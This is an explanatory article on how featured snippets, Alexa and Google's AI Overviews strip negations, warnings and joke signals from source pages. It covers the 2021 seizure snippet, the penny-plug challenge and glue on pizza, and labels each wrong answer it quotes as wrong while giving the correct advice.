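# How search answers and AI summaries drop the warnings in their sources

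## How search engines and AI systems turn a page into an answer

Search engines, voice assistants and AI systems answer many questions themselves instead of only pointing to pages. They find a relevant page, take a piece of it, and then show the piece, read it aloud or have a language model write something from it. Answer extraction means choosing a piece of a document and showing or speaking it as the answer. Google reported in 2018 that the firm Stone Temple had tested Google's extracted answers and related formats and found 97.4 percent of them accurate.

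Some answers are wrong even though the page is right and the system copies it word for word, because the system leaves out the passage's frame. The frame is the surrounding text that shows readers how to interpret the passage, such as a heading, a negation, a warning, a refutation, or a sign of a joke. In 2021, for instance, Google showed a list of things not to do during a seizure as though it were first aid. Pages that depend heavily on their frame are often cautionary sources, documents that describe an act or a claim in order to warn against it or refute it. An answer that recommends what its source advises against, or asserts what its source denies, is a reversal.

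A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows above its ordinary results. A spoken answer is often a similar passage that an assistant reads aloud on a phone or smart speaker. An AI Overview also appears above Google's results, but a language model writes it from several pages.

### What an answer can lose

The following examples are invented and harmless.

- A negation in a heading. A laundry page lists errors under the heading "How not to wash a wool sweater". Without the heading, the errors (a hot wash, a fast spin) look like instructions, which is wrong: wool needs cool water and gentle handling.
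- A warning around a described act. A gardener writes that she watered her cactus every day and that it rotted. An answer that keeps only the daily watering is bad advice, since a cactus should dry out between waterings.
- A refutation. A baker mentions the mistaken belief that bread stays fresh longer in the refrigerator, and refutes it. An answer that repeats the belief is false: bread goes stale faster there and keeps better in a bread box.
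- A sign of a joke. A humor columnist suggests ironing lettuce flat for sandwiches, which would only ruin it (washing and drying it is enough). Without the name of the column, the suggestion looks like a kitchen tip.
- A condition, meaning a limit on whom, when or where a statement applies to. A library lets students borrow twenty books and everyone else five. "You can borrow twenty books" is true for students only.
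- A degree of certainty. A local historian writes that a bridge may date from 1740, and the answer gives 1740 as the date.

When a search answer or AI summary drops a negation, a warning or a refutation, it reverses what the source said. When it drops a condition or a "may", it usually overstates the source, which does make the claim, but more narrowly or more weakly. An overstatement can do just as much damage as a reversal if the missing condition applied to the person asking. Jokes are harder to classify, since a humorist doesn't exactly deny what she writes.

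Invented content is a different problem, because the language model adds something that no source contains, and restoring the frame would not help. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 single claims and used a language model to check each claim against the pages that the Overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims. Another 7.0 percent appeared in none of the cited text that the researchers could retrieve, 2.7 percent contradicted a cited page, and for the remaining 1.4 percent the sources disagreed with each other. The 7.0 percent probably overestimates invention, because the researchers did not read cited social media pages, and some live figures, such as temperatures, had changed before they checked.

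That count has no separate category for lost frames. A reversal, if the checker detected it, would be included in the 2.7 percent along with ordinary misreadings. A lost condition could even pass as supported. Xu and colleagues' examples of loose but acceptable support include a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., although the source for that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

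Some sources are themselves wrong. In the same 2018 post, Google admitted that its snippets had repeated the false claim that Barack Obama was planning a coup, and blamed this on giving too little weight to how authoritative a page was. Using better sources fixes that kind of error but does much less to prevent lost frames, because careful medical and consumer pages are where one expects to find lists of things to avoid. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources was largely independent of how faithfully the claims reflected those sources.

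### Cutting the page and fetching the pieces

Suppose someone searches for "how to wash a wool sweater", and the index contains a page titled "Laundry tips". Halfway down, the page has a section headed "How not to wash a wool sweater", which lists three errors: a hot wash, a fast spin, and hanging the sweater up wet. The next section gives the right advice: wash it by hand in cool water and dry it flat.

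Nobody outside Google can say exactly what its systems would do with this page, because companies do not publish the full pipelines of their current products. Even how Google chooses sources is unclear. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 29.8 percent of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The steps below come from patents, research papers and Google's general descriptions, but a patent does not prove that a company uses the method today.

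Many systems begin by cutting documents into chunks, the short pieces that they index. *Scoring candidate answer passages* (Baker, Venkatachary and colleagues, 2018), a Google patent, describes building candidate answers from units as small as one sentence or one table cell. This step canSeparate a passage from context elsewhere on the page, such as the "not" in a heading, the name of a humor column at the top, a condition in the introduction, or a refutation two paragraphs later. A "may" inside the sentence normally stays with it. Google tells site owners that they don't need to break their pages into small pieces for its AI features, because its systems can handle several topics on one page and show the relevant part. That guidance doesn't establish whether a heading stays with the list below it.

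Next, a retriever scores documents or chunks for relevance to the question. The list of errors is relevant to a question about washing wool, and experiments are needed to show how well retrieval scores can separate a claim from its denial. The retriever can also fetch the chunk with the errors and leave behind the chunk with the warning or the correction. The wording of the question matters too. Google reported that people who asked whether reptiles are good pets and people who asked whether they are bad pets got contradictory snippets, because its systems sometimes favored pages that matched the slant of the question. Seven years later, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) still listed this weakness for AI Mode, its conversational form of search, with iguanas as the example.

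Google produces AI-written answers with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer from them. The model also sends several related searches at once, which Google calls query fan-out. Google gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". If the person had added that a rabbit lives on the lawn, a search for the best herbicides could easily leave that out before any page is retrieved.

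### Choosing the passage

To produce an answer, the system has to choose a passage. Baker and colleagues do this by adding up several signals, including how many words from the question appear in the passage and how many "answer terms" do. Answer terms are words that appear on many of the top-ranked pages but are rare elsewhere. If most top-ranked pages on storing bread mention the refrigerator, "refrigerator" gets a high weight, whether the advice is to use one or avoid it.

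They also lower the score of a passage that joins text from two sections, or that opens with a "discourse boundary term" (presumably a word such as "however"). Both rules make sense. A passage that starts with "however", for example, is missing the text it responds to. But corrections often start that way, so they can lose points too. On the wool page, a passage that contained both the errors and the right advice would lose points for crossing a section boundary.

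Another Google patent, *Context scoring adjustments for answer passages* (Gupta, Venkatachary and colleagues, 2018), does use headings. Its system compares the question with the headings above each candidate passage, from the page title down to the nearest one, and raises the passage's score when they are similar. For "how to" questions, it also raises the score of lists. The system limits the length of a passage and shows the one with the highest adjusted score. On the wool page, this could promote the list of errors. "How to wash a wool sweater" and "How not to wash a wool sweater" differ by one word, so a method that matches terms would rate them as very similar and raise the list's score twice, once for its heading and once for being a list. The passage comes from the text under the heading, so the heading would help the list get chosen, but its "not" would be missing from the answer.

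Google has described a milder case from its own results. A search for how the Romans told time at night used to return a snippet about sundials, which don't work in the dark. The snippet answered the broader question of how the Romans told time. The page it came from also explained that Romans used water clocks at night, but the system's confidence in that passage was too low for Google to show it.

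### How an extractive reader scores a span

A reader is the model that takes retrieved text and picks or writes the answer. The classic extractive reader picks: it returns a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built one that researchers copied widely. The question and the passage go into the model together, and the model computes a list of numbers $T_i$ for each word $i$ of the passage. Training adds two more such lists, $S$ for "start" and $E$ for "end". Multiplying $S$ with $T_i$ (a dot product) gives a score for how well word $i$ would begin the answer, and $E$ does the same for the end. A span from word $i$ to word $j$ gets

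$$\text{score}(i,j) = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \ge i,$$

and the reader returns the span with the highest score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the same rule.

Only the two ends of the span enter the sum. Take the passage "It is a mistake to wash a wool sweater in hot water. Use cool water and dry it flat." and the question "How should I wash a wool sweater?" With invented numbers, the leading candidates might come out like this:

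| Span | Start | End | Total | Is it good advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wash a wool sweater in hot water" | 4.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | No, hot water shrinks wool; use cool water |
| "wash a wool sweater in hot water. Use cool water and dry it flat" | 4.1 | 3.1 | 7.2 | Only the second sentence; the first half is wrong |
| "Use cool water and dry it flat" | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 | Yes |
| "It is a mistake to wash a wool sweater in hot water" | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | Yes, as a warning |

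The winning span is an instruction to use hot water, which is wrong for wool, because wool should be washed in cool water. The span wins because "wash" looks like the beginning of an answer to "How should I wash". A span that included the warning "It is a mistake to" would have to start at "It", which has a start score of 0.8, compared with 4.1 for "wash".

Devlin and colleagues also let the reader model return no answer. The model computes a score for "no answer" and returns a span only if the best one beats that score by a set margin. If the no-answer score here were 2.0 and the margin 1.0, the hot-water span would pass easily. The margin tests whether the passage contains something that fits the question, and this passage does.

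A real reader could do better than this toy one. In BERT, the numbers for each word depend on the text on both sides of it, so "mistake" can lower the start score of "wash" if the model has been trained to do that. The usual training data did little to teach this. The first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has about 100,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, and the model learns to find where the answer begins and ends. On that task, BERT's best system scored 93.2 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while people scored 91.2. On a second version, in which some questions have no answer in the passage, BERT scored 83.1 and people scored 89.5.

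Training can't help a model account for a negation it never receives. If the heading "How not to wash a wool sweater" is in a different chunk from the three instructions under it, the model receives only the instructions.

### Copying, rewriting and showing

A snippet copies a passage and omits the text around it. If the passage starts or ends mid-sentence, the omitted text can include a "may" or an "only if". A language model that writes the answer can lose anything on the list above, even when its input includes the whole frame. It might shorten "may date from 1740" to "dates from 1740", or attach a figure from one page to a group of people from another. It can also restore missing context, since it processes more text than it shows and could identify a list as a list of errors. Google acknowledged in its 2025 document that AI Mode, like AI Overviews, may "misinterpret web content or miss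 context".

How much of the missing context a reader can recover depends on what the product shows of its source. A featured snippet shows a passage followed by a link to the page, so the reader can see the surrounding context with one click. In *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019) examined 163,412 Polish queries that produced snippets. About 70 percent of the snippets were paragraphs and 28 percent were lists, typically recipes or symptoms of a disease.

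A spoken answer gives the listener less context than a written one. Google said in 2018 that its assistant names the source page aloud and puts a link in the Google Home app, but someone washing a sweater by hand is unlikely to open it. Speech also omits visual cues, such as a red cross beside each item or quotation marks around a claim that the author rejects.

An AI Overview cites more pages, with a median of eight in Xu and colleagues' data. "How" questions are among the most likely to produce one, and 84.3 percent did. Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to open the links. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that Google would put more links beside the text they support and, on desktop, show the site's name or the page's title when someone hovers over a link. For the wool page, that preview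 would show "Laundry tips" but not the word "not", which is in a heading halfway down the page.

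## The 2021 seizure snippet and other lists of what not to do

On October 16, 2021, the Twitter user @soft posted a comparison between a Google answer and its source page. The search was "had a seizure now what", and the source was a University of Utah Health page titled "What to Do During & After a Seizure". Google's featured snippet presented four items from the page as advice, but the page had listed them as things not to do. Someone helping a person through a seizure should turn them on their side, keep their mouth empty and stay until it ends.

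*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), a test of how search models handle negation, reprinted the snippet. The table below puts each wrong item next to the correct advice. Most of that advice comes from Hawaii Pacific Health and University of Utah Health's current page, *How to Recognize the Signs of an Epileptic Seizure*. The advice on mouth-to-mouth breathing and on food comes from the original list, with its "do not" restored.

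| Wrong advice in the snippet | What to do instead |
|---|---|
| Wrong: "Hold the person down or try to stop their movements" | Don't restrain the person, since both of you could get hurt. Move hard or sharp objects out of the way. |
| Wrong: "Put something in the person's mouth (this can cause tooth or jaw injuries)" | Keep the mouth empty and turn the person on their side. People can't swallow their tongues. |
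| Wrong: "Administer CPR or other mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure" | Don't do this during the seizure. Call 911 if the person stops breathing. |
| Wrong: "Give the person food or water until they are alert again" | Give nothing to eat or drink until the person is alert again. |

The Utah page also advises calling 911 if a seizure lasts more than two minutes or if a second one follows immediately.

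According to the CDC's *First Aid for Seizures*, about one in ten people in the United States may have a seizure at some point, and most seizures last only a few minutes. A bystander who searches during one has little time to open the source and compare it with the search answer.

The technology news site The Verge confirmed the result at the time. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*, which mentions the seizure case alongside a newer one, reported that the same search no longer produced the result by late December. Google doesn't seem to have said what it changed. It may have removed only that snippet, as it does when users report one that breaks its rules.

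### How the "do not" probably got lost

In PhoneArena's retelling, the original page has "DO NOT" in front of each of the four acts. Google would then have had to delete two words from the start of every line, which would be very strange. The capitalized verbs ("DO NOT Hold", "DO NOT Administer") suggest a simpler layout, with one "do not" above four bullets that each began with a verb. This is an inference, and so is most of what follows. Google has confirmed only that the problem was missing context.

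That layout is fragile in English because the verb after "do not" has the same form as a command, so bullets that complete the phrase turn into orders once the phrase is gone. The person searching wanted to know what to do next, and four orders look like an answer. If the heading had been "Avoid" and the bullets had begun with "holding" and "putting", they would at least have looked odd as instructions.

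The scoring methods in Google's patents would have favored the list too, if Google was using anything like them. The page's title matches a request for steps after a seizure, and Gupta and colleagues' method raises the score of lists for "how to" questions. Baker and colleagues' method favors text containing words that many top-ranked pages share. Pages on seizure first aid tend to warn against putting anything in the person's mouth, so the word "mouth" would raise the score of a list of errors as much as a list of correct steps. A page with that title presumably had some advice on what to do as well, and nobody outside Google knows why the snippet showed the prohibitions instead.

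The snippet kept part of the warning, the parenthesis about tooth and jaw injuries, which the page gave as the reason to keep things out of the person's mouth. Without the "do not", the injuries look like a side effect of a recommended treatment, when in fact nothing should go in the mouth at all. The last item has a similar problem. On the page, "until they are alert again" follows "do not give" and marks when eating and drinking become safe. In the snippet it marks when to stop giving food and drink, which reverses the correct rule of waiting until the person is alert. A careful reader might have noticed that something was wrong in both places, and in principle a program might have too, even if it had never received the heading.

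As on the wool page, the negation could have disappeared when Google's system cut up the text, or only when it displayed the bullets without their heading. Robertson's August 2022 article in The Verge, *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, quotes Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, on the case. Nayak said that such errors were about making sure that the algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context", which fits both explanations. Showing the heading would have been enough to warn a human reader, whether or not the system had interpreted it correctly.

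### The rattlesnake answer of May 2024

A featured snippet copies its text, so it can't repair a list that has lost its heading, but a language model could in principle. Google began rolling out AI Overviews widely in May 2024, and on May 19 a user named Erin Ross posted a screenshot of one about rattlesnake bites, writing that it recommended "the exact things you *are not supposed to do*". Mayo Clinic's *Snakebites* advises people to call 911, move away from the snake, stay still and calm, and take off jewelry and tight clothing before the swelling starts. People should not use a tourniquet, apply ice, cut the bite or try to remove the venom.

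Nobody seems to have established which page the answer drew on. *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024), a Fortune article named after another bad answer from that week, reproduces Ross's post but doesn't name a source for the snakebite advice. *Google's AI Search Fails* (Ellis) calls the advice exactly wrong but doesn't name a page either.

How to classify the case depends on where the answer came from. The answer may have been a reversal like the seizure snippet, built from a list of prohibitions that had lost its heading. It may also have come from a page that describes folk remedies in order to refute them. National Capital Poison Center's *Rattlesnake bites* lists several "treatments" and then states that none of them help and most make things worse. A system that cut the text just before that statement would present useless or harmful treatments without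 the refutation, when the correct course is to keep the person still and get medical help. But some old first-aid books did recommend cutting the bite and sucking out the venom, which doctors now advise against in favor of getting to a hospital. If the model relied on something like that, the source itself was wrong and the model didn't drop a heading or refutation. The model could also have made the advice up.

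The evidence that the answer appeared is also weaker than for the seizure snippet, which The Verge confirmed. Responding to that month's criticism, Google said that some of the circulating examples were doctored or that it couldn't reproduce them, the Associated Press reported in The Independent. When the AP asked Google what to do about a snake bite, it got an answer that the biologist Robert Espinoza called "impressively thorough". That doesn't show that Ross's screenshot was fake, because a differently worded question can lead to different pages, and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

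A model that rewrites text had two advantages over a snippet in avoiding this fault. It could combine several pages, and reputable pages on snakebites agree with each other. Its training data also presumably included the standard advice many times, so a list that recommended a tourniquet (wrong for a rattlesnake bite, which needs a hospital) should have looked suspicious. But Google designed these answers to be based on web pages, and a model that follows its sources closely will also follow a source that has been truncated.

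A harmless case from the same week suggests that general knowledge was not much of a safeguard in 2024. Someone asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and the AI Overview falsely stated that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. It gave similarly impossible dates for Harry Truman and John Kennedy. As Morris explains, no president ever graduated from the school, and the dates came from a university page about alumni who share presidents' names. The page made that clear. Here the source is known, the page was right, and the answer lost the frame even though a model had rewritten the text. The model's training data surely included the fact that Jackson lived in the nineteenth century. (In Google's *AI Overviews*, its own account of that month's errors, the company attributed some others to satire and forum jokes.)

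### What Google changed in 2018 and 2022

Google had faced pressure over featured snippets for years before the seizure case. Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* criticized the company for singling out one listing as though it were the best answer. Its examples included a snippet that named several presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, though there is no conclusive evidence that they were.

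In its 2018 post, Google answered this criticism mainly with measures against bad sources. It gave its search raters more detailed examples of low-quality pages and said it might show no snippet for searches prone to returning them. These measures would not have stopped the seizure snippet, which came from a hospital system's sound advice.

Two of the format changes in the same post come closer. Google was considering a label for snippets that answer a slightly different question from the one asked. The sundial snippet, which didn't explain how Romans told time at night, would have been labeled "How did Romans tell time?" A label like "What should you not do during a seizure?" would have made the 2021 snippet correct without changing the list. But to write that label, Google's system would have had to identify which question the list answered, and it evidently hadn't.

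The other idea was to show more than one snippet, partly to deal with contradictions like the one about reptiles as pets. A second snippet with the right first aid would have contradicted the first, and a bystander might have noticed, though that's a lot to ask in an emergency. Sarah Presch of the firm Dragon Metrics later found that snippets still took opposing statements from the same article depending on how the question was phrased, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds*.

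Google also relied on users to report bad snippets through a feedback link. That works for a famous case, but about 15 percent of Google searches on a typical day have never been made before, so many bad snippets will reach someone before anyone can report them.

Accuracy tests could also miss this kind of error. Nguyen (2021), published in a medical library journal in the month of the seizure snippet, described a 2019 study that checked Google's answers to the ten most common health questions of the previous year. The questions Nguyen quotes are requests for definitions, such as "What is a keto diet". Those probably lead to lists of what not to do much less often than "now what" does.

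In August 2022, ten months after the seizure snippet, Google announced two further changes. One change involves the callout, a word or short phrase in larger type above the passage in some snippets. A language model called MUM (Multitask Unified Model) now checks whether other high-quality pages agree with the callout, even if they use different words. For a search about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, the callout is "8 and ⅓ minutes". Google had once highlighted the distance from Pluto instead. Nayak told reporters that the method "doesn't establish something is trustworthy" and only looks around the top results.

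The other change was to show snippets less often for questions with a false premise, by 40 percent according to Google. The company's example was a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which had returned the date of Lincoln's death.

Neither change would have caught the seizure snippet, as Nayak acknowledged when reporters raised it. The question had no false premise, and the agreement check, as Google described it, applies to callouts, which can't fit four separate acts into one short fact. If Google extended the check to whole lists, it would have to compare the pages' advice as well as the actions they mention. Other seizure pages mention holding the person down, but always as a mistake, since the right thing is to let the movements run their course. A comparison that overlooked the word "don't" would count those pages as support for the wrong advice.

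Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches*, which covered the announcement, found that a search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" returned the CDC's advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC meant with tweezers, and nobody should use their teeth, but the snippet left out the tool. Even a perfect agreement check would probably miss this error, because many reliable pages would agree with the sentence about steady pressure.

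### Writing "do not" in every item

Publishers can protect a list by repeating the negation in each item. If every bullet on the Utah page had begun with "Do not", the snippet would still have been correct even if Google had dropped the heading or shown only two of the four items. Search engines could get a similar effect by storing the heading with every chunk, but a hospital's web editors don't control that.

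Several health publishers already write this way. Mayo Clinic's list is headed "What to avoid", yet every item still begins with "Don't". Hawaii Pacific Health does the same for seizures and adds reasons. Its line about keeping things out of the mouth also explains that the helper risks breaking the person's teeth or getting bitten, and placing the reason next to the prohibition makes them harder to separate. The National Capital Poison Center begins each correct step for a rattlesnake bite with "Do". None of these pages mentions search engines, and their writers may simply have had hurried readers in mind.

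The wording matters because systems can also cut within a line. Mayo Clinic's advice not to "cut the bite or try to remove the venom" uses one "Don't" for two acts. If a system kept only the words after "or", it would show "try to remove the venom", which is wrong because removing venom at the scene is not first aid and the person needs a hospital. UC Davis Health's *Tips for staying safe during rattlesnake season* (2022) is safer because its single sentence against ice, tourniquets, sucking out venom and cutting the bite repeats "do not" before each of the four. The repetition is clumsy, but any complete clause taken from the sentence is still a prohibition.

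Even this can't protect against an extractive reader. It could start its span at "use a tourniquet", as it started at "wash" in the wool example, and turn a warning against using a tourniquet into advice to use one.

How much the remedy helps also depends on the kind of answer. If a search engine copies whole lines, it doesn't need to process negation, because the reader can see the "do not" in the snippet. This matters because Weller and colleagues found that most of the search models they tested ignored negation. If a language model writes the answer, the repeated "do not" gives it more chances to get the meaning right, but it may still get it wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested the two layouts in a live search engine and counted the reversals, so the case for repetition rests on reasoning about how extraction works.

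Another option is to write fewer prohibitions. The current University of Utah Health page has five instructions for seizures with jerking movements. Four are positive, such as rolling the person onto their side and loosening clothing around the neck. The fifth, "Do not put anything in the person's mouth," contains its own negation, so nothing on the page depends on a "do not" in a heading. It is unclear whether the snippet prompted the new wording. However, the list no longer warns against restraining the person, which can injure both them and the bystander. A bystander whose instinct is to hold someone still would have to learn elsewhere to clear the space around the person instead.

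Google's current help page on featured snippets includes a policy that snippets on medical and other public-interest topics shouldn't contradict expert consensus, but it gives no advice on how to write lists of prohibitions. The seizure snippet contradicted medical consensus, although its source page did not. Google also stops showing any featured snippets from a website if many of that site's snippets violate Google's policies. Applied literally, this rule would penalize a hospital whose correct warnings Google kept cutting in the wrong place.

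Publishers also can't choose which passage Google takes. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact complained about this after checking a greatly exaggerated claim that three million people had attended a march (police estimated between 110,000 and 150,000). Its article included a summary of the finding, but the description in Google's search results used text from deep within the page.

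## The Alexa penny challenge, glue on pizza and reports mistaken for advice

Repeating "do not" in every line keeps a list of errors from being mistaken for advice. It doesn't help much with a news story about a dangerous craze, because the reporter has to describe the craze to warn people about it, and that description is often a complete sentence with no negation.

Ten weeks after the seizure snippet, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa read out a passage of this kind. On December 26, 2021, Kristin Livdahl tweeted that her ten-year-old daughter had asked Alexa for a challenge and been given a dangerous stunt that involves touching a coin to a live, half-inserted plug. Nobody should try this, because it can cause shocks and fires. The BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* quotes a British fire station manager who warned that people can lose fingers, hands or arms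 this way.

The girl had wanted a bit of exercise when she asked for a challenge. The weather was bad, and she had been following a gym teacher's YouTube videos, with exercises such as rolling over with a shoe balanced on one foot. The plug stunt, however, had been going around for about a year on TikTok, where a challenge is often a dare.

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) reported that Alexa's answer came from an article warning about such stunts. UC San Diego hosts a machine-written description of Livdahl's screenshot, which may not be word for word. In it, Alexa announces something "found on the web", names the site ourcommunitynow.com, and continues with "The challenge is simple" and instructions involving a coin and a plug, which are dangerous and which nobody should follow.

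Other warnings about the craze could have gone wrong in the same way. CBS News' *Don't Do It* forbids the stunt in its headline, but the sentence explaining the stunt addresses the reader as "you" and would pass for instructions if a system quoted it alone. Safe Electricity's *TikTok Challenge + Electricity = Danger* happens to use a safer construction. Its explanation starts with "The challenge involves" and continues with verbs ending in "-ing", so it reads as a description even on its own.

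Amazon's customer support replied to Livdahl within a few hours, and late the next day she tweeted that the company seemed to have fixed the problem. Amazon told the BBC that it had updated Alexa so it would not recommend such activity in the future, but did not say whether the update blocked one page, one topic or a whole type of request.

### What a listener misses

If Google had shown the same sentence as a featured snippet, the page's title would have appeared with it, and a title like "Don't Do It" would have made the purpose obvious. Alexa gave only the website's name, from which a listener couldn't tell why somebody wrote the article. The girl also heard that name before she knew what it was a source for, and she couldn't glance back at it. The Alexa app did keep a written record, and the screenshot came from there.

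In this case Livdahl was in the room with her daughter and yelled "No, Alexa, no!" She later wrote that the girl was too smart to do it anyway.

Philosophers distinguish between using a sentence, which means asserting it (or, with an instruction, giving it), and mentioning a sentence, which means quoting or reporting it. The article mentioned the instructions for the stunt, whereas Alexa used them. Alexa did say "According to", which normally marks a mention, but this made things worse because it credited the website with recommending an act that its article warned against.

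### The African country that begins with K

In August 2023, people who searched Google for "country in africa that starts with k" got a featured snippet with the false claim that no African country begins with that letter. The snippet included Kenya only as the closest candidate. Futurism's *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023) covered the mistake that month.

The text came from ChatGPT by way of the website Emergent Mind. *Emergent Mind finally went viral* (Mazur, 2023), by the site's owner, explains that the site posted the exchange to help people understand that they should not blindly trust ChatGPT's responses. The page was therefore meant as a warning, though perhaps not one that was easy to recognize. Mazur told the fact checkers at Full Fact that the site's examples included some incorrect ones, so a ChatGPT answer wasn't necessarily wrong just because it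 appeared there.

The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) reported that by November Google's snippet was citing a different page, a post on the message board Hacker News that quoted Emergent Mind, which had quoted ChatGPT. Both sources had only quoted the false sentence, but Google presented it as an answer. The magazine's reporter also tried Google's experimental AI answers, a forerunner of AI Overviews. They repeated the false claim that no African country begins with K, then added that Kenya is a country in Africa. The same tool stated an anonymously sourced rumor about a celebrity divorce as fact.

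Google left the Kenya snippet up on purpose. Nayak, the Google vice president, told The Atlantic that the company manually removes snippets that break its policies, but not those that are untrue but harmless, because it would rather fix the underlying problem. Mazur left his page up too, because he considered it Google's job to keep false information out of its answers.

Mazur reacted differently in November, when Full Fact (2023) found two Google snippets from his site falsely claiming that eating glass is good for your health. Eating glass is dangerous. Mazur said ChatGPT had produced the text after someone asked it to lie, but Full Fact couldn't verify this. Both snippets had disappeared by November 15, after Full Fact contacted Google and Mazur. Mazur had deleted the page by then, so it's hard to know whether Google fixed anything.

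Fact checkers face this risk with everything they publish, because they have to print a false claim to refute it. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) describes a small survey of how the organization's recent fact checks appeared in Google's ordinary results. In 10 to 15 percent of searches, the text under the link suggested that Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion.

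### Glue on pizza, May 2024

In May 2024 someone typed "cheese not sticking to pizza" into Google, and the AI Overview wrongly suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The right amount of glue in pizza sauce is none. Digital Trends (2024) traced the suggestion to an eleven-year-old comment on the forum Reddit, clearly a joke. Its author, as 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* pointed out with some glee, went by the name in that headline. (The $60 million is what Google reportedly pays Reddit each year for its data.)

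The Reddit user gave the advice himself rather than quoting someone else, but he didn't mean it, so this isn't a confusion of use and mention, or at least not a simple one. The signs that he didn't mean it were all outside the sentence, in a silly username and a casual forum thread that Reddit readers could see. The sentence itself is deadpan, and "non-toxic" and an exact measurement make it sound more careful than a lot of real cooking advice. The AI Overview reproduced it almost word for word without the username or the thread.

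Google first called such errors "isolated examples", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* (2024). It then published a fuller account that gave several causes.

One problem was what Google calls a data void, a topic with little good content. Its example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked this before or written about it seriously, but a company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The AI Overview relied on that copy and wrongly recommended eating rocks. The article had lost some of the context that marked it as a joke before Google's systems used it, because a joke looks much more like information on a geology company's site than on a satirical one.

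Google attributed the glue error to "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. It also conceded that in a small number of cases its system had misinterpreted the language of a page. And it complained about faked screenshots, naming supposed answers about dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression that it said had never appeared. (It didn't mention the rattlesnake answer either way.)

Google reported making more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and humor, and restricted user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice. It also stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries where they hadn't been helpful and added restrictions for health questions. For misread pages, it mentioned only unspecified improvements to its algorithms and the removal of answers that broke its policies.

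Google also said that fewer than one in seven million unique queries had produced an AI Overview that violated its content policies. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited answers, so it doesn't measure how often AI Overviews were wrong.

### Glue on pizza, June 2024

A few weeks later Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". The AI Overview again gave a wrong answer, an eighth of a cup. This time it cited Business Insider, whose reporter Katie Notopoulos had made and eaten a glue pizza because of the first error. The Verge's *Google still recommends glue for your pizza* confirmed the result with its own search and noted that the right answer, no glue, didn't appear.

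Other reporters soon got different results. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reports getting no AI Overview, but a featured snippet from a recent news article gave the same wrong advice about how much glue to add. 9to5Google found no AI Overview for the query or similar ones and concluded that Google had switched them off. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that Fortune's reporters couldn't reproduce the result either.

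McMillen's result fits poorly with Google's account from May. The query should have been easy to catch, since it assumes that some amount of glue is right, but the new detection of nonsensical queries evidently missed it. The limits on satire and forum posts didn't apply, because Business Insider is a news outlet. By June, plenty of reliable articles mentioned the glue advice and made it clear that it was wrong, though one could still call the topic a data void in the sense that nobody had written a serious guide to putting glue in pizza sauce. Google's system misinterpreted those articles, a kind of error that Google had described in May as rare.

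Most of the fixes that Google described in May sort queries and sources into types. This sorting can keep a system from using joke forums, and it probably prevented many bad answers. But it doesn't help the system distinguish a respectable article that recommends something from one that reports it as a blunder. The featured snippet shows that Google's older system, which copied text instead of having a language model write the answer, made the same mistake.

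The Business Insider article was an awkward source because Notopoulos did put glue in a pizza, so "an eighth of a cup" may have been a true answer to a question about *her* pizza. An article warning about the plug stunt, however, doesn't describe the reporter following the instructions.

Roytburg compared the episode to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s in which people coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography. No one was playing a prank in the glue case, but every journalist who covered the error repeated the wrong amount and so gave Google another page to find it on. They could probably have avoided this only by not reporting the answer.

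Google's simplest remedy was to show fewer AI Overviews. Roytburg cites an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that the share of search results with an AI Overview fell from 84 to 15 percent, while Android Authority reports a fall from 27 to 11 percent. The two estimates clearly measure different things, and Google said BrightEdge's figures were unrepresentative.

### Did anyone really want to know?

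Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that these famous wrong answers are in a sense correct. Once an absurd answer has gone viral, the people who search for it already know the truth. They want to see the absurd answer, laugh at it and post it, so a sensible reply from Google disappoints them. Sarkar therefore advises researchers not to use such examples as evidence of AI's risks or as reasons to redesign it.

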